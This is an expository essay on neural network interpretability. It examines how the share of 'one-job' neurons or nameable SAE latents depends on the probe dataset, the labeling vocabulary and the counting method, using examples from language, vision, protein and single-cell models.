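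"V shape" and "cat face or car front" might describe the neuron's responses to ordinary photographs equally well, but they lead to different predictions about other images. An investigator can therefore test the "V shape" explanation. If the neuron detects V shapes, it should fire on a plain V drawn on a white background and stop firing on a car if someone edits the V out of the picture.

People find explanations so easily that a proposed link between concepts needs testing. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare "Tornado" mode. The link might be that tornadoes occur in Colorado, or that the two words end in the same three letters. An investigator who would have accepted either link, or any of a dozen others, has learned little by finding one. A fairer method would be to mix pairs of concepts that share a neuron with pairs from different neurons, then have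 people judge how closely each pair is related without knowing which kind it is.

### Do 90 percent of neurons have one job?

What counts as one concept became a public dispute in October 2026, when Cammarata published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Each neuron has two *poles*, one for positive activation and one for negative. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata and colleagues estimated that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

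The essay contrasts this with two results from 2023. The OpenAI project that labeled the neurons of GPT-2 XL found about 1.7 percent of them interpretable by its most generous measure. Fewer than 1 percent of the labels reached the stricter score of 0.8. In a study of a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on a rating scale, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

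The 1.7 percent and 90 percent figures measure different things, so the rise doesn't show that neurons became fifty times more interpretable. The most important difference is that the 2023 project measured how well labels fit, so a neuron with a single job could fail because it had a bad label. The project did not find that the other 98.3 percent of neurons had several jobs each.

Counting poles instead of neurons can also raise the share that have one main job. If 10 percent of poles lack a single main job, then between 10 and 20 percent of neurons have at least one such pole. The other neurons have one main job per pole, so they can have two jobs each. This way of counting is reasonable if the two signs work separately, but most people would take "a neuron with one job" to mean one job across both signs.

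The models and tools also differ. Cammarata's experiments on image classifiers suggest that newer architectures have more legible neurons. Cammarata also describes a neuron for the Titanic that seemed to have several unrelated functions until the researchers looked at the text that followed each activation. The neuron was often active just before the word "boat", which the tool had missed because it analyzed only the preceding text.

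The last difference is the treatment of weak activations. The Titanic neuron fires weakly on stories about other voyages and on steam engines, and a neuron for Donald Trump fires weakly on MAGA hats and on people connected with him. Including these activations makes a neuron look less like a detector of one thing. When Cammarata considered only strong activations in a few small sets of neurons, about 97 percent of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. This is an easier standard to meet than having one main job, since a neuron with two related jobs also meets it.

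Cammarata acknowledges most of this, and explains in a footnote that the share depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what the investigator views as "one thing". For example, closely related idioms in two languages could count as one thing or two. Cammarata describes the number as a rough pointer, included because early reviewers felt lost without one, and calls the whole essay a working hypothesis.

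### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata thinks the reason several things share a neuron matters much more than how many there are. The essay's main explanation is *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron starts by detecting one thing during training and then extends to others that develop from it, as a branch grows smaller branches. One neuron first detected the letters "iy". It then grew to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

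Each step makes sense, since "diy" contains "iy" and stands for "do it yourself". But the first and last items have nothing obvious in common, because two things can each be related to a third without being related to each other. Counting everything on the chain as one concept gives one concept here, while requiring every pair of items to be related gives at least two. The first rule is risky because a long enough chain of associations can connect almost any two things.

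The explanation still matters for understanding a network. If superposition put unrelated concepts in the same neuron because they didn't interfere with each other, many other groupings would have worked almost as well, so knowing one of the neuron's concepts would be little help in guessing the others. If the neuron grew by recursive generalization, its later concepts developed from earlier ones, and an investigator who knows about "diy" has a good chance of guessing the rest.

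Researchers can test this by saving copies of a network throughout training and checking whether each new response a neuron develops starts close to one it already has. Cammarata reports watching neurons grow this way and seeing the pattern everywhere. A strict test would again need a comparison, such as how often a new response looks close to the old responses of another neuron chosen at random.

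The naming definition does not take this history into account. Applying it means comparing a label with the activations of a finished network, so the result is the same whether the three jobs developed from one another or ended up together by accident.

### Counting what a neuron does

Tigges and colleagues, whose November paper is a companion to Cammarata's essay, avoid some of these difficulties by grouping a neuron's activations by function and treating similarity of meaning as a secondary question. For each activation, they trace which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons used it. They then cluster these small circuits and call each cluster a *mode* of the neuron. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had either a single mode or one mode with overwhelmingly more causal influence than the others. The rest had only a few modes that mattered. Tigges and colleagues also say that some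 neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Counting modes depends less on human words, but it still requires a rule for when two circuits are similar enough to count as the same mode. The stricter the rule, the more modes a neuron has, from just one up to a separate mode for every activation.

It also matters whether rare modes count as much as common ones. Ecologists have the same problem when they count the species in a forest where nearly every tree is an oak. One of their measures, applied to a neuron whose modes have shares $p_1,\dots,p_k$ of its total influence, is

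$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

A neuron with three equal modes has an effective number of 3. If the modes' shares are 96, 2 and 2 percent, the effective number is 1.08, although the neuron still has three modes. A single label would describe this neuron well for most purposes, but one of the 2 percent modes might be the important one for an auditor searching for a rare and dangerous behavior.

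Shone and Dunlap counted concepts in what a neuron writes. Each layer of a language model adds its results to a running total, known as the residual stream, which later layers read. Shone and Dunlap explain that a neuron's contribution to this total is its activation $a(x)$ multiplied by a list of numbers $w$ that stays the same for every input:

$$\text{contribution}=a(x)\,w$$

A neuron that fires in fifty unrelated contexts still adds the same vector $w$ in all of them, in different amounts. The neuron that adds "John" therefore has at least two concepts if we count inputs, but only one if we count outputs. Older work mostly counted inputs. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites work from 2020 in which neurons in a small language model each fired on an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns. Each of those neurons could still have only one concept if we count outputs.

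The formula allows $w$ to combine two concepts, such as "John" and "Tuesday". Shone and Dunlap's finding that neurons contribute two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases is therefore a discovery about these models, not a consequence of the formula. But their test only counts concepts contributed at the same time. When the activation is negative, the neuron adds the opposite of $w$, which could represent something unrelated, so the test would not count a neuron as contributing two concepts if it contributed one when its activation was positive and the other when it was negative.

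The test also depends on turning $w$ into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that the representations a model can report are a small part of what it computes, and that much more of its processing is automatic. If part of a neuron's contribution belongs to that automatic processing, a readout in words could show one clear concept and miss that part.

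### The case against "already clean"

Several researchers thought the essay claimed too much. In the news summary, Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models.

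Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be right. An investigator can name the main job of 90 percent of a company's employees and still have very little idea how the company makes a decision. Similarly, naming each neuron's job is only a first step toward explaining how millions of them work together. Cammarata agrees that we don't yet know how much combinations of neurons matter.

The most detailed reply so far on these combinations is *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), which measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token. The method keeps the most active neurons and sets the rest to zero, allowing the model's average prediction error to rise by 2.9 percent, as in the Goodfire paper. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times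 as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

This shows how much work remains even if 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job. If 2 to 4 percent of poles were also not understood in the largest Gemma 3 model, a single token would involve roughly 6,000 to 11,000 neurons whose role nobody could describe. This doesn't test the 90 percent claim itself, for which inneratom-ai promises a separate labeling study.

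The reply also raises a possible problem with counting concepts in mixture-of-experts models, which divide many of their neurons into groups called experts and use a router to choose a few experts for each token. A neuron in an expert receives only the tokens the router sends there, so it may seem to respond to one thing because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two models, the neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method, rather than the router, sorted the tokens. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model in the Goodfire paper, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself. The problem doesn't affect the 90 percent figure, because Qwen3-32B has no router.

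Other work supports treating neurons as reasonable units, whatever the exact share of them that have one job. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis for describing a model's computation as SAE latents. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that superposition is likely in the residual stream, which needs much more compression, but not in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If so, most neurons could have one job while the residual stream still contains many concepts that no single neuron represents. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts the Goodfire results are based on, since a neuron with one job on ordinary documents might have others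 on gibberish or malicious prompts.

### Latents that almost match a letter

People can argue about how many concepts "cat or car" and "do it yourself" contain. Zhang and colleagues studied the first letters of words, where the human concepts are clear. They took 36 SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B and ran them on 168,964 tokens. For each letter, they looked at the latents that fire on at least 70 percent of the tokens beginning with that letter, and chose the one that fires on the fewest tokens overall.

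Pairing 36 SAEs with 26 letters gives 936 combinations. The latent closely matched the letter in only about 47 of them (5 percent), and most of the other latents were too broad. For example, the latent for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". The latents tended to include tokens with the letter in second place, so Zhang and colleagues say they represent roughly "the letter near the start". Even that description isn't exact. A rule for the "b" latent scored 0.93 on tokens held back for testing but had an $F_1$ of only 0.55 on the model's whole vocabulary.

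An investigator who uses only the ordinary concept of a first letter would need at least two labels for such a latent, "begins with b" and "has b in second place", and might call it polysemantic. Another who accepts "b near the start" as a concept would count only one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that whether a unit is polysemantic depends on the human vocabulary. In their framework, the set of inputs on which a unit fires is itself a concept, even if people have no name for it.

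The mismatch also affects how the concepts are organized. Every token that begins with "tw" also begins with "t", so the latent for "tw" should fire on a subset of the tokens that activate the latent for "t". Zhang and colleagues checked 58,104 such pairs and found this relationship in only 0.8 percent. In 39 percent, both concepts led to the same latent. In another 29 percent, neither latent's set of tokens contained the other's. The latent for "tw" fell under the one for "w" instead of the one for "t", as one would expect if the latents represent letters near the start of a token.

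Zhang and colleagues also tested combinations of latents, which bears on whether a vocabulary should include "and", "or" and "not". In 31 percent of cases, a rule described well the set of tokens on which two latents both fire. For example, a latent for forms of "add" and another for verbs to do with sorting overlapped on words for adding, inserting and deleting, with an $F_1$ of 0.94. In only 1 to 4 percent of cases did a rule work for the set of tokens on which one latent fires and the other doesn't. A length limit that counts "A and B" and "A but not B" as equally long doesn't account for this difference.

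## How do the labeler's words and test data change the answer?

Under the written-out definition, whether a unit is a feature depends on the probe dataset $D$ and the vocabulary $V$ as well as on the network. An investigator can test how much these choices matter by relabeling the same network's units with different data or different words.

### One unit on two collections of text

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) compared BERT neurons across different collections of text. The sentences that activated a neuron most strongly could seem to share a simple concept in one collection and a different concept in another. Directions that combine many neurons had the same problem.

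"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" traces the illusion partly to the text, since an ordinary collection covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences, and partly to the geometry of BERT's activations. If similar sentences have similar activations, the sentences farthest along almost any direction will tend to resemble each other, so a labeler who reads a few of them will usually find something they share.

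Suppose a unit fires on 200 passages in a collection of sports reports and 200 in a collection of business articles. The table gives the precision of three labels, meaning the share of these passages that each label fits.

| Label | Sports reports | Business articles | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throwing a baseball | 190/200 = 0.95 | 2/200 = 0.01 | 192/400 = 0.48 |
| Asking investors for money | 0/200 = 0 | 184/200 = 0.92 | 184/400 = 0.46 |
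| The word "pitch" | 196/200 = 0.98 | 192/200 = 0.96 | 388/400 = 0.97 |

An investigator with only the sports reports could call this a baseball feature, and one with only the business articles could call it a fundraising feature. Both labels have a precision above 0.9, and neither investigator made a scoring mistake. The label "the word 'pitch'" does better on both collections, but the difference on either one alone is small enough to overlook.

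Combining the collections helps only if the mixture is reasonably even. If a share $w$ of the firing passages comes from sports reports, a label's precision on the mixture is

$$P=w\,P_{\text{sports}}+(1-w)\,P_{\text{business}}$$

With $w=0.95$, "throwing a baseball" still has a precision of 0.90, so a large and varied dataset can hide the problem if nearly all the examples come from one kind of text.

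*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) partly addresses the illusion. It studies neurons that promote a particular next token, using examples from the Pile, a dataset assembled from many smaller collections. Each neuron's strongest examples came from at least two of these collections, which makes consistent behavior better evidence of what the neuron does. A labeler who saw the "pitch" unit fire in both sports and business writing would be unlikely to label it "baseball". But the paper leaves weaker activations to future work and acknowledges that the illusion could still occur for a neuron whose strongest examples all come from one kind of text.

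Shone and Dunlap list this dependence on the dataset among the reasons researchers moved away from studying neurons. Looking at a neuron's outputs avoids part of the problem, because its output weights don't depend on which passages the investigator collected.

### One vision model and two sets of photographs

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, counted how many neuron labels change when the dataset changes. They used Network Dissection to label neurons in a scene classifier, once with 19,733 images from ADE20k and once with 10,103 images from Pascal. Both datasets are part of Broden, the collection that Bau and colleagues assembled.

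A total of 123 neurons passed the usual cut-off of 0.04 on both datasets. Of these, 60 received very different labels according to the main text, or 69 according to the full list in the appendix. For example, neuron 239 was labeled "pool table" on ADE20k and "horse" on Pascal. Neuron 257 barely passed as "tent" on ADE20k, with a score of 0.042, but scored 0.279 as "bus" on Pascal. Other changes were harmless, such as "plant" becoming "potted plant". Two investigators, each using a different one of these datasets, would agree that all 123 neurons were features but disagree about what roughly half of them represented.

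Ramaswamy and colleagues thought these neurons were not simply polysemantic, because only 7 of the 69 scored above 0.04 for both of their labels. But this check is unreliable for rare concepts. Network Dissection counts a unit as firing on 0.5 percent of the dataset, so if horses cover only 0.01 percent of the pixels, a neuron that fires on every horse can score at most $0.0001/0.005=0.02$. Concepts do vary this much in how common they are. Dogs appear in 12 percent of the Pascal images but only 0.5 percent of the ADE20k images. Some of the 69 neurons may therefore respond to both concepts but fail the check because one of the concepts is rare.

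The two datasets also have different lists of concepts, so the neuron experiment changes both the words and the pictures. In another experiment, Ramaswamy and colleagues kept the words fixed. For each of 32 concepts found in both datasets, they trained one classifier on the network's activations for ADE20k images and another on its activations for Pascal images, then compared the two classifiers' directions. The classifiers detected their concepts well, but the average cosine similarity between the two directions was below 0.1. The directions for "rock" were almost exactly perpendicular.

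Some of this difference may be noise, because training a classifier on a limited number of examples never gives exactly the same direction twice. Comparing classifiers trained on two halves of one dataset would show how much of it is noise. The photographs could also matter, since bedrooms in Pascal tend to be close-ups of a person or animal asleep on a bed, while those in ADE20k show the whole room.

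Ramaswamy's team recommends choosing probe data similar to the network's training data. They suggest measuring the similarity by retraining the network's last layer on the probe images to reproduce the original network's predictions. The retrained layer reproduced 75.7 percent of the predictions on ADE20k and 63.7 percent on Pascal, so ADE20k was the better choice for this network, though still a poor match.

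### Ordinary text and unusual text

Test data that matches the training data makes sense for someone who wants to describe a network's usual behavior. An auditor also needs to know what the network will do in situations its developers didn't foresee. This is why testingthewaters asked in November 2026 which texts Goodfire's results about neurons are based on.

The post proposes several kinds of text for testing whether neurons look simpler on ordinary documents than on unusual inputs:

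- made-up patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt
- random words strung together
- "glitch" tokens, which make models behave strangely
- system prompts and other documents that developers emphasize during training
- jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training

The post also argues that a useful explanation of a model's behavior should tell an investigator more than reading the prompt would. It reports no experiments, so it gives a reason to run the tests but no evidence about how neurons would perform on them.

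Tigges and colleagues had already tested neurons on new text, but a model wrote that text to match the neurons' labels. Searching for unusual passages that activate a neuron but don't match its label would test this worry better.

Whether an activation counts as strong depends on the data. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. A percentile ranks an activation against the others on a particular collection of text, so a level that is rare on web pages could be common on jailbreak prompts.

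Zhang and colleagues make the general point with two measures of error. Let $C$ be the set of activations that belong to a concept and $\theta$ the set on which the unit fires. The set $C\,\triangle\,\theta$ contains every case where the two disagree. Then

$$e_{\mu}=\mu(C\,\triangle\,\theta),\qquad e_{\nu}=\nu(C\,\triangle\,\theta)$$

where $\mu$ gives the probability of each case in the dataset and $\nu$ gives its probability in a wider space, which can include activations that the dataset never produces. A small $e_\mu$ doesn't guarantee a small $e_\nu$. Suppose a label is wrong on every jailbreak and right on everything else. If one test passage in 10,000 is a jailbreak, the label's error rate in the test is 0.01 percent, but an auditor who studies only jailbreaks will find that it is always wrong.

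### What a list of concepts leaves out

A procedure that chooses labels from a list can never return a concept that is missing from the list, just as the Jacobian lens can return only single tokens. It returns the nearest listed concept, or none. Suppose a unit fires on a share $q$ of the cases of a listed concept and on nothing else. Its precision is 1 and its recall is $q$, so

$$F_1=\frac{2q}{1+q}$$

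With a cut-off of 0.5, the unit gets a label that is too broad if $q$ is at least one third and no label if $q$ is smaller, so it never gets the right label.

Biology offers a clear test of this limitation because its labels come from databases that experts maintain. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns by predicting hidden ones. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained SAEs on a small version of the protein language model ESM-2. They compared the latents with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of what biologists know about proteins.

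One latent fires on exactly two amino acids in every tyrosine recombinase domain in Simon and Zou's test set. This domain is a section of a protein hundreds of amino acids long. Swiss-Prot labels the whole domain but apparently has no label for the two positions. Against the domain label, the latent had perfect precision but a recall of 0.011, which makes its $F_1$ about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore counted recall by domain instead of by amino acid, which raised both recall and $F_1$ to 1. This is reasonable because the latent does identify the domain, but the label still doesn't distinguish it from any other latent that fires somewhere in the same domain.

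A listed concept can also be too narrow. Three latents matched "TonB-dependent receptor beta barrel", a barrel-shaped structure in certain proteins, with $F_1$ scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. The latent with the highest score was specific to these receptors, but the other two fired on beta barrels more generally. With a cut-off of 0.5, all three would appear in a list of features under the same name.

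The choice of list can even determine whether a network has any features. Simon and Zou shuffled the weights of ESM-2 and trained SAEs on the result. None of the latents matched a biological concept from Swiss-Prot, but hundreds were strongly associated with a particular type of amino acid. The shuffled network therefore has no features unless the list also includes the names of amino acids.

### The habits of a language-model labeler

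A language model can write a label that is on nobody's list, but its training text makes some labels more likely than others. One way to describe this is to compare two labels, $c_1$ and $c_2$, after the labeler has seen a set of examples $E$:

$$\frac{P(c_1\mid E)}{P(c_2\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid c_1)}{P(E\mid c_2)}\times\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}$$

The last fraction is how much more natural $c_1$ seemed than the other label before the labeler saw any examples. A language model doesn't have to calculate this, but the formula shows what to expect when the examples fit both labels.

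How much the labeler's habits affect the label depends on the data. The latent that fires on "coff" in both "coffee" and "coffin" could be labeled "coff" or "coffee". Suppose 98 percent of the passages that activate it are about coffee, and the labeler sees 20 of them. The chance that all 20 are about coffee is $0.98^{20}$, or about 0.67, so 20 coffee examples would favor "coffee" over "coff" by only 1.5 to 1. But if the labeler already considered "coffee" 100 times more likely, the odds in its favor would become about 150 to 1. Including more passages about funerals would correct the label, because even one example containing "coffin" would be strong evidence against "coffee".

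Similarly, in biology, Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026) point out in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* that labels from language models depend on what scientists have already written about the proteins and may not make full use of the proteins' structure. A latent for a much-studied protein family is more likely to get a detailed label than an equally regular latent for an obscure family.

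A language model will also write a description for nearly any unit. In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), GPT-5 agents labeled all 16,384 latents of an SAE trained on the protein model ESM-C. The labels fall into 14 categories, including structural motifs (3,096 latents) and binding sites (2,984). *RumiFold* (2026) reports on an SAE with the same number of latents, also trained on ESM-C, and finds that only 21.3 percent of the active ones matched a Swiss-Prot concept. The two results are compatible because a latent needed only a description to be counted in the first paper but had to pass a test to be counted in the second.

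### How many protein latents have names?

The table compares results for the smallest version of ESM-2. InterPro is a resource that combines several protein databases.

| Study | Labels allowed | Standard | Share of latents labeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Zou | Swiss-Prot concepts | $F_1$ above 0.5 | Under 20% |
| Setlur and colleagues | InterPro entries for individual amino acids | Better than chance | 42–68%, depending on the layer |
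| Setlur and colleagues | Any InterPro entry, position, sequence pattern or local shape | Better than chance | 87–95%, depending on the layer |

The studies used separately trained SAEs and very different standards. In the work by Setlur and colleagues, a latent fires on about 1 percent of amino acids, so random guessing scores very low, and a label can be significantly better than chance but predict poorly. The lower two rows are easier to compare with each other. They share the same latents and standard, so the increase from one to the other comes from allowing more kinds of label.

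Most of the increase comes from local shape. Setlur's team described the surroundings of each amino acid with 44 measurements, such as how sharply the chain bends and twists, and used them to train a classifier to predict where a latent fires. This method alone covered 84 to 94 percent of latents. It also separated latents that had the same database label.

The classifier shows that these latents respond to something regular, but someone would still have to translate the classifier into a short label that people understand, such as "a tight bend", before the latent met the naming definition. There is also some evidence that the shapes affect what the network computes, because removing latents associated with a shape changed the model's predictions of which amino acids touch in the folded protein, and the change was in the expected direction.

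### Cells that neither an expert nor a database could explain

In *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025) compared a human labeler with a database. They studied two models, scGPT and scVI, that learn from measurements of each gene's activity in individual cells. The probe dataset contained 592,317 immune cells.

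To find out which genes drive a latent, the researchers paired cells that activated it strongly with similar cells that did not. They replaced one gene's value at a time with its value in the paired cell and measured how much the latent's activation changed. An immunologist then tried to interpret the resulting genes for 20 latents and 20 neurons from each model, without knowing which were which. Separately, an algorithm checked whether the most important genes were concentrated in any process listed in the Gene Ontology, a standard catalog of what genes do.

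The latents were easier to interpret than the neurons, but nearly half of them matched neither the expert's knowledge nor a known process. This figure is uncertain because the expert saw only 40 latents, which alone gives a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, and because another immunologist might have recognized different ones. The expert also relied on outside resources that the viewing tool did not yet include.

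The expert and the algorithm sometimes gave the same latent different kinds of labels. For one latent, the expert wrote "plasmacytoid dendritic cells", a type of immune cell, while the algorithm returned "positive regulation of immune response". The algorithm could not have given the expert's answer because its list contained biological processes and no cell types.

The catalog also lists no process for 270 of the 1,200 genes that scGPT takes as input, and for 5,113 of the 8,000 that scVI takes. A latent that depended only on genes with no listed process could not match one, however consistently it fired. Claye and colleagues call this the "streetlight effect", after the habit of searching where the light is good instead of where the answer is.

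### A meaningless unit or an incomplete database?

A latent that matches nothing in a database may track nothing in particular, something that biologists know but have not entered, or something that nobody has noticed yet.

Suppose a latent fires exactly where a certain kind of binding site is present, but the database records only a share $r$ of those sites. The latent fires on every recorded site, so its recall is 1, but its measured precision is only $r$, which gives an $F_1$ of $2r/(1+r)$. The same formula holds for a unit that fires on only part of a listed concept, so $F_1$ alone can't show whether the database has a gap or the label is too broad. Precision and recall should therefore be reported separately, since missing entries lower precision while a label that is too broad lowers recall.

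Low precision could also mean that the latent fires on other things. If it fires on 100 proteins and the database lists the site in 80, someone has to examine the other 20 to see whether they have the site. Simon and Zou use latents this way to suggest annotations missing from protein databases. They also found a group of latents that Swiss-Prot concepts did not label but that they identified as responding to glycosyltransferases, enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. Biologists already had a name for these enzymes, so the latents went unlabeled because the list of concepts was inadequate.

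*RumiFold* counts a missing annotation as a negative, so it treats its label scores as lower bounds. This is correct for precision, which can only rise when curators add entries, but not always for $F_1$. New entries at sites where the latent doesn't fire lower its recall, which may lower its $F_1$.

Gaps will probably remain common because filling them takes laboratory work. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, one major database of short functional patterns in proteins contained only about 350 of them in 2025.

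Measurements can show that a latent means something before anyone has a label for it. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* looks for latents associated with a high melting temperature in nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. Some fired on features already known to stabilize the molecules, such as certain chemical bonds. Others fired on amino acids that nobody had identified as stabilizing. A laboratory could replace those amino acids and measure the melting temperature again. A drop would be good evidence that the latents had detected a real source of stability.

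Researchers can also check whether a latent reappears in different data. Claye's team trained SAEs on two separate collections of immune cells and looked for pairs of latents with nearly the same direction. Such pairs were more common for scVI than for scGPT. The latents in one pair shared none of their ten most important genes, but the genes belonged to the same family. Noise in one dataset is unlikely to produce the same latent in another, though a quirk of the underlying model could.

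### People differ in what they can name

"A concept people can name" also leaves open which people. Majid, Roberts and colleagues (2018), in *Differential Coding of Perception in the World's Languages*, asked speakers of 20 languages, including three sign languages, to describe colors, shapes, sounds, textures, tastes and smells. They measured how consistently speakers of the same language described the same thing, using an index that gives the probability that two randomly chosen speakers use the same description:

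$$D_S=\frac{\sum_i n_i(n_i-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of speakers and $n_i$ is the number who gave description $i$. If seven of ten speakers call a taste "bitter", two call it "sour" and one calls it "strong", the index is $(42+2)/90$, or 0.49.

The languages differed greatly in which senses their speakers could describe consistently. Smells were hard to name in most of the languages, but not all, and the order of the senses from easiest to hardest to describe varied between languages. These differences were partly related to what mattered in each culture. If a network had a unit for a particular smell, speakers of one language might name it at once, while speakers of another might describe it in many different ways.

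Having a word for something can also affect whether someone notices a pattern. In *Finding Categories Through Words*, Zettersten and Lupyan (2020) taught English speakers new categories based on colors or shapes, some easy to name in English and others hard. Across seven experiments, people learned faster and more accurately when the features were easy to name, even though the categories had the same structure. Zettersten and Lupyan suggest that a short name makes a hypothesis easier to form, so "it's about redness" comes to mind more readily than "it's about that pinkish-purplish color".

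Similarly, a person labeling a unit has to work out what a set of examples has in common. The experiments suggest that labelers will more often miss a pattern that is hard to name, even if they could have described it in a few words. When that happens, the label is missing partly because of the labeler's language.

People also apply familiar words imperfectly. Ramaswamy's team gave people concept-based explanations of a classifier, then asked them to recognize the concepts in photographs and guess the classifier's output. People given 8 concepts recognized about 72 percent of those present in each image, while people given 32 recognized about 57 percent. Human judges may therefore give a label a lower score when they check it alongside many others.

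### A feature for whom, and on what data?

These results mean that "$u$ is a feature" is an incomplete statement under the naming definition. The complete statement is "$u$ is a feature for labelers with vocabulary $V$ on dataset $D$". Whether it is true is still a matter of fact, just as we can measure whether a shelf is within reach once we know who is reaching.

A defender of the definition can reply that if a unit gets the same label from many labelers on many datasets, leaving out the labeler and dataset does little harm. This is a good reply for units that pass such a test, and the test often takes little work. Haque and colleagues, for instance, took their antibody sequences from an unrelated project on the coronavirus and expect that a random sample of the same size would give qualitatively the same results. Labeling the latents again on such a sample would test this.

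The available figures suggest that labels are often unstable. In the vision model, between 44 and 51 percent of the neurons that passed on both datasets kept the same or a similar label. Agreement between people can be higher. In the Network Dissection study, raters accepted 91 percent of the human-written labels for one layer, but accepting someone else's label is easier than arriving at the same one independently.

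Agreement about *whether* a unit has a name is less informative still, because much of it can happen by chance. A standard correction is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. If two labelers each call 90 percent of units nameable, they will agree on 82 percent of units even if their judgments are unrelated. An observed agreement of 85 percent would then give a kappa of only 0.17.

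If labelers with different backgrounds independently write the same label, and it predicts the unit's activations on several kinds of data, the label is very probably good. If they all fail to find a label, that is weaker evidence that none exists, because they may all lack the same word. Two copies of a language model would probably both lack it, so a fairer test would use people who know different things, such as an immunologist and a structural biologist.

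## What do networks compute that nobody has words for?

A part of a network may lack a name because nobody has described it yet, because only a formula describes it accurately, because every accurate description is very long, or because people could never learn the concept. Someone can coin a missing name, but a concept that people could never learn would be a permanent counterexample to the naming definition, as the structure in the AlphaFold case would be if no chemist ever came to understand it.

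### A visual pattern nobody had named

Image classifiers such as InceptionV1 contain neurons that fire where fine detail on one side of a small patch meets a smooth or blurry area on the other. Photographs often have these boundaries along the edges of objects, as where the fur of a dog in focus meets the blurred lawn behind it. Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) described these neurons in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, where "frequency" means how rapidly brightness varies across the image.

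Let $H$ be the amount of fine detail on one side of the patch and $L$ the amount of coarse, smooth pattern. A simplified version of such a neuron is

$$a=\mathrm{ReLU}\big[(H_{\text{left}}-H_{\text{right}})+(L_{\text{right}}-L_{\text{left}})\big]$$

A patch of uniform fur gives zero, because the two sides cancel out. Schubert and colleagues traced how connections from neurons in earlier layers produce this pattern, and found that later neurons combine the result with other cues to detect object boundaries. These neurons therefore had a clear function before anyone had a word for it. Network Dissection could not have given them the right label, because its list contained only concepts that already had an English word.

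However, the researchers built the new name from existing words, and a newcomer can learn it in a minute. Language could already express the concept, but people had not thought to look for it. The same may be true of some unlabeled latents in models of proteins and cells.

### Addition by rotation

Some computations can be described exactly in mathematical terms. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small network on addition modulo 113 in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). The network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and must output their sum, minus 113 if the sum is 113 or more.

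The network had learned to do this by rotation, much as people add hours on a clock. It represents a number $x$ as a point on a circle, at the angle $wx$, by storing the cosine and sine of that angle. To add $y$, it has to turn the point through a further angle $wy$, and two standard identities give the result:

$$\cos(w(x+y))=\cos(wx)\cos(wy)-\sin(wx)\sin(wy)$$

$$\sin(w(x+y))=\sin(wx)\cos(wy)+\cos(wx)\sin(wy)$$

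On a 12-hour clock, $w$ is 30 degrees. Nine o'clock is then at 270 degrees, and five hours is a turn of 150 degrees. The identities give

$$\cos(420^\circ)=0\times(-0.87)-(-1)\times0.5=0.5$$

$$\sin(420^\circ)=(-1)\times(-0.87)+0\times0.5=0.87$$

This is the point at 60 degrees, or two o'clock. The method needs no separate step to subtract 12, because 420 degrees and 60 degrees are the same point on the circle.

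The network uses frequencies $w=2\pi k/113$, where $k$ is a whole number. It gives every candidate answer $c$ a score based on $\cos(w(x+y-c))$, which is 1 for the correct answer. With only one value of $k$, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, which is too close to the correct answer's score. The network adds the scores for five values of $k$, which widens the gap because a wrong answer that scores close to 1 for one value usually scores much lower for others. Removing these five frequencies from the output ruined the network's performance, while removing the rest did not.

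### Is a frequency a human name?

One of the five values was $k=14$. A unit with activation $\cos(2\pi\cdot14x/113)$ would be most active, among small numbers, on 0, 8, 16 and 24. A labeler who saw only those inputs would probably write "multiples of 8". But the unit would be more active on 105 (0.998) than on 104 (0.75), even though only 104 is a multiple of 8. The label "the component at frequency 14" predicts every activation exactly.

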